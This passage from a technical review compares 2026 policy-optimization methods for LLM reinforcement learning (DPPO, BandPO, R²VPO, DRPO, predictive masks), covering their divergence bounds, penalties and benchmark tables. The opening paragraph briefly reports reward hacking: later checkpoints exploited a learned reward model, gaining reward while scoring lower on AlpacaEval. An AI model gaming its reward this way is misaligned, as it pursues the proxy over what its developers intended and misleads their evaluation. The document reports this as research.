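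DPPO also helped when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at training step 150 had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO. Later checkpoints earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Limiting each batch's updates does not prevent a model from exploiting a flawed reward over many batches.

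### BandPO's bounds

BandPO, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, starts from a trust region over the whole vocabulary and works out how far one token's ratio can go without leaving it. The cheapest way to change one token's probability is to scale all the others by a common factor, since any other arrangement adds divergence without moving the token further. For a token with old probability $p$ and a divergence defined by the function $f$, the bounds are therefore the two solutions for $\rho$ of

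$$p\,f(\rho) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-p\rho}{1-p}\right) = \delta.$$

For TV and for the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared distance of the ratio from 1, they are

$$\rho_{\text{TV}} = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{p}, \qquad \rho_{\chi^2} = 1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{\delta(1-p)}{p}},$$

cut off where a probability would leave the range from 0 to 1. KL has no such closed form, so BandPO finds its bounds numerically.

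The left-hand side of the equation is the binary divergence. BandPO with KL therefore drops the same tokens as DPPO's binary KL version when the old probabilities are the same, and both teams chose a threshold of 0.05. Comparing the binary KL with the threshold directly would also avoid the numerical solver, whose overhead Li and colleagues list as a limitation. They didn't include DPPO as a baseline, but their experiments in effect test its KL rule independently.

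The table gives average accuracy in percent on AMC 2023 and the two AIME exams, with 32 attempts per problem. The last column gives results for a version of BandPO in which Li and colleagues loosened the bounds for common tokens to match clip-higher's.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-higher | BandPO | BandPO, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
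| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 47.2 |

BandPO beat clip-higher by 0.8 to 3.1 points. Loosening the bounds for common tokens lowered scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points, which is the most direct evidence that tighter bounds on those tokens help. The team ran each experiment three times but doesn't report the spread, so the smaller differences could be noise.

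The measurements of clipping are clearer. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO and twice as many as clip-higher, but it clipped different ones. Under the fixed bounds, about 20% of clipped tokens were rewarded tokens with probabilities below 0.2, and this share reached 60% during GRPO's first 50 steps. BandPO reduced it to almost zero. BandPO's entropy settled at about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

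### Penalties instead of a cutoff

A penalty can limit the policy without dropping any tokens. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), from January, uses the fact that when two policies are close, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of the ratio. Its method, R²VPO, maximizes the average of

$$\rho\,\hat A - \lambda(\rho-1)^2,$$

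so each token's gradient is $\big(\hat A - 2\lambda(\rho-1)\big)\,\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.04. For an advantage of +1, the push on a rewarded token reaches zero at a ratio of 13.5 and then reverses.

R²VPO is meant to preserve learning from rare tokens, but its penalty depends on the ratio, which overstates changes to rare tokens and understates changes to common ones. If a rewarded token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the bracket is 1 − 0.08 × 99 = −6.9, and multiplying by the ratio of 100 gives about −690. The penalty therefore pushes the token's probability down very hard, although that probability has risen by less than 0.01. For "equals" at a ratio of 0.808 in a wrong answer, the penalty weakens the downward push by less than 2%.

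With fresh data, R²VPO roughly tied with clip-higher or trailed it. R²VPO's average score was 27.8% against clip-higher's 28.0% on a 1-billion-parameter model, 57.6% against 57.5% on a 7-billion one, and 29.5% against 30.9% on a 1.5-billion one. This version made only one update from each batch, so the ratios would have stayed near 1 and the penalty would have had little effect.

The paper's main gain comes from a version that reuses answers from the last four rounds. This version raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 34.2%, compared with 29.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's best score with about half as many new answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, however, it scored 56.3%, below clip-higher. The paper has no clip-higher run that reuses the same data, so the gain could come from the reuse as much as from the penalty.

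*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, which several of DPPO's authors published in June 2026, applies a penalty to probability instead. It objects that DPPO's mask is abrupt and never corrects a token. With a threshold of 0.15, a token that has moved by 0.149 keeps its full gradient and one that has moved by 0.151 gets none, and nothing pulls the second token back. Its method, DRPO, maximizes

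$$\rho\,\hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\delta}\,p\,(\rho-1)^2,$$

which multiplies the token's usual gradient by

$$w = 1 - \text{sign}\big(\hat A(\rho-1)\big)\,\frac{|q-p|}{\delta}.$$

As a token's probability moves away from its old value, $w$ falls smoothly from 1 to zero at a shift of $\delta$. Beyond that, $w$ is negative and pulls the probability back. If the update is already moving the probability back, $w$ is above 1 and strengthens the update. The factor $p$ makes the limit depend on the change in probability instead of the ratio. The factor $|\hat A|$ keeps the turning point at $\delta$ whatever the size of the advantage. R²VPO lacks that factor, so an advantage of 0.125 moves its turning point from a ratio of 13.5 to one of 2.6. Removing $|\hat A|$ from DRPO made training unstable and lowered scores.

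DRPO matched or beat the best baseline in all six settings, which covered models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Clip-higher was generally unstable and often collapsed in the 8-bit runs.

However, these runs set $\delta$ to 12.5. A probability can't move by more than 1, so the paper's formula keeps $w$ between 0.92 and 1.08, and the penalty could weaken an update by at most 8% and never reverse it. The other value the team tried, 2.5, keeps $w$ between 0.6 and 1.4, so it couldn't reverse an update either. Unless the training code scales the penalty differently from the printed formula, the experiments never tested the pull back toward the old policy, which was the main argument for the method.

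With $\delta$ at 12.5, DRPO is almost an importance-weighted policy gradient with no limit. The team ran that unlimited version too, and its accuracy declined during training in three of the six settings, from 25% to 17% on the 4-billion-parameter model. Perhaps a few percent of extra or missing weight can prevent such a decline when it accumulates over many updates, or the difference could be variation between runs. DPPO did about as well as DRPO in the fully 8-bit setting after the team raised its threshold to 0.6, which would let a token's probability fall from 0.99 to 0.39.

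### Predicting the direction of the divergence

DPPO has another problem that a penalty on the sampled token doesn't fix. It measures how far the distribution has moved, but uses only the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would move it further. Suppose the probabilities of "so", "wait" and "but" go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.51, 0.0001 and 0.4899, and a correct answer continues with "so". Top-K DPPO drops the token because the divergence is large and the ratio for "so" is slightly above 1. But raising the probability of "so" would mostly lower that of "but", which has risen too far, and this would bring the policies closer together.

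Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, derived a test for this. If a small gradient step makes the sampled token $k$ more likely, the KL divergence changes in proportion to

$$\dot D = (q_k-p_k) + \sum_i q_i(p_i-q_i).$$

In the example, this is 0.01 − 0.147 = −0.137, so the divergence would shrink and their mask keeps the token. The ratio test uses only the sign of the first term. For the binary KL, the two tests always agree, so the correction matters only with a richer approximation such as top-K.

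Models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters trained better with the new mask than with DPPO's, but the difference between the masks is small. In 61 trials, an average of 1,435 tokens were outside the trust region, and the two masks treated about 82 of them differently. The next update moved 34.2% of the tokens that only the new mask kept further out, compared with 36.9% of those that only the old mask kept. Zhou and colleagues call this effect modest, and it seems too small to explain much of an improvement in scores.

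### Tests by other teams and use in practice

Zhou and colleagues also found that training with clip-higher collapsed in two 8-bit settings where training with the divergence masks remained stable. The DPPO, DRPO and predictive-mask papers share authors, a base model and much of their training data, so this finding doesn't independently confirm the DPPO results.

In October 2026, a separate group tested DPPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with eight updates per round (Cai, Guo and colleagues, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*). The table gives average scores in percent on four math and four coding benchmarks.

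| Method | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO, binary TV | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| Cai and colleagues' best rule | 41.5 | 59.7 |

DPPO beat all four older methods on math by at least 3.9 points but scored half a point below DAPO on code. Cai and colleagues had no particular reason to favor DPPO over their own rule, although DPPO is a special case of the framework they promote. Their model is dense, so the test doesn't show whether another group could reproduce DPPO's stability on mixture-of-experts models.

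Their own best rule multiplies the log of the ratio by the token's old probability and drops the token when the result passes a threshold of about 0.22. A token with probability 0.99 can fall to 0.79, as under PPO, while a token at 0.01 can rise without any practical limit. This rule did best by giving rare tokens more room, while limiting the most common ones about as much as PPO does. Li and colleagues' loosened version of BandPO is evidence that restricting common tokens further helps, but the effect was small. The case for giving rare tokens more room is therefore considerably stronger.

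The open-source training library verl includes the binary TV and KL versions of DPPO as settings, with a script for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, according to its documentation page *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026). That makes independent tests easier, but it isn't evidence that any released model was trained with DPPO. There is clearer evidence that penalties have been used in production. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* reports that the recipes for the Kimi k1.5 and K2.5 models penalize the squared log of the ratio, which limits relative changes in probability, as PPO does.
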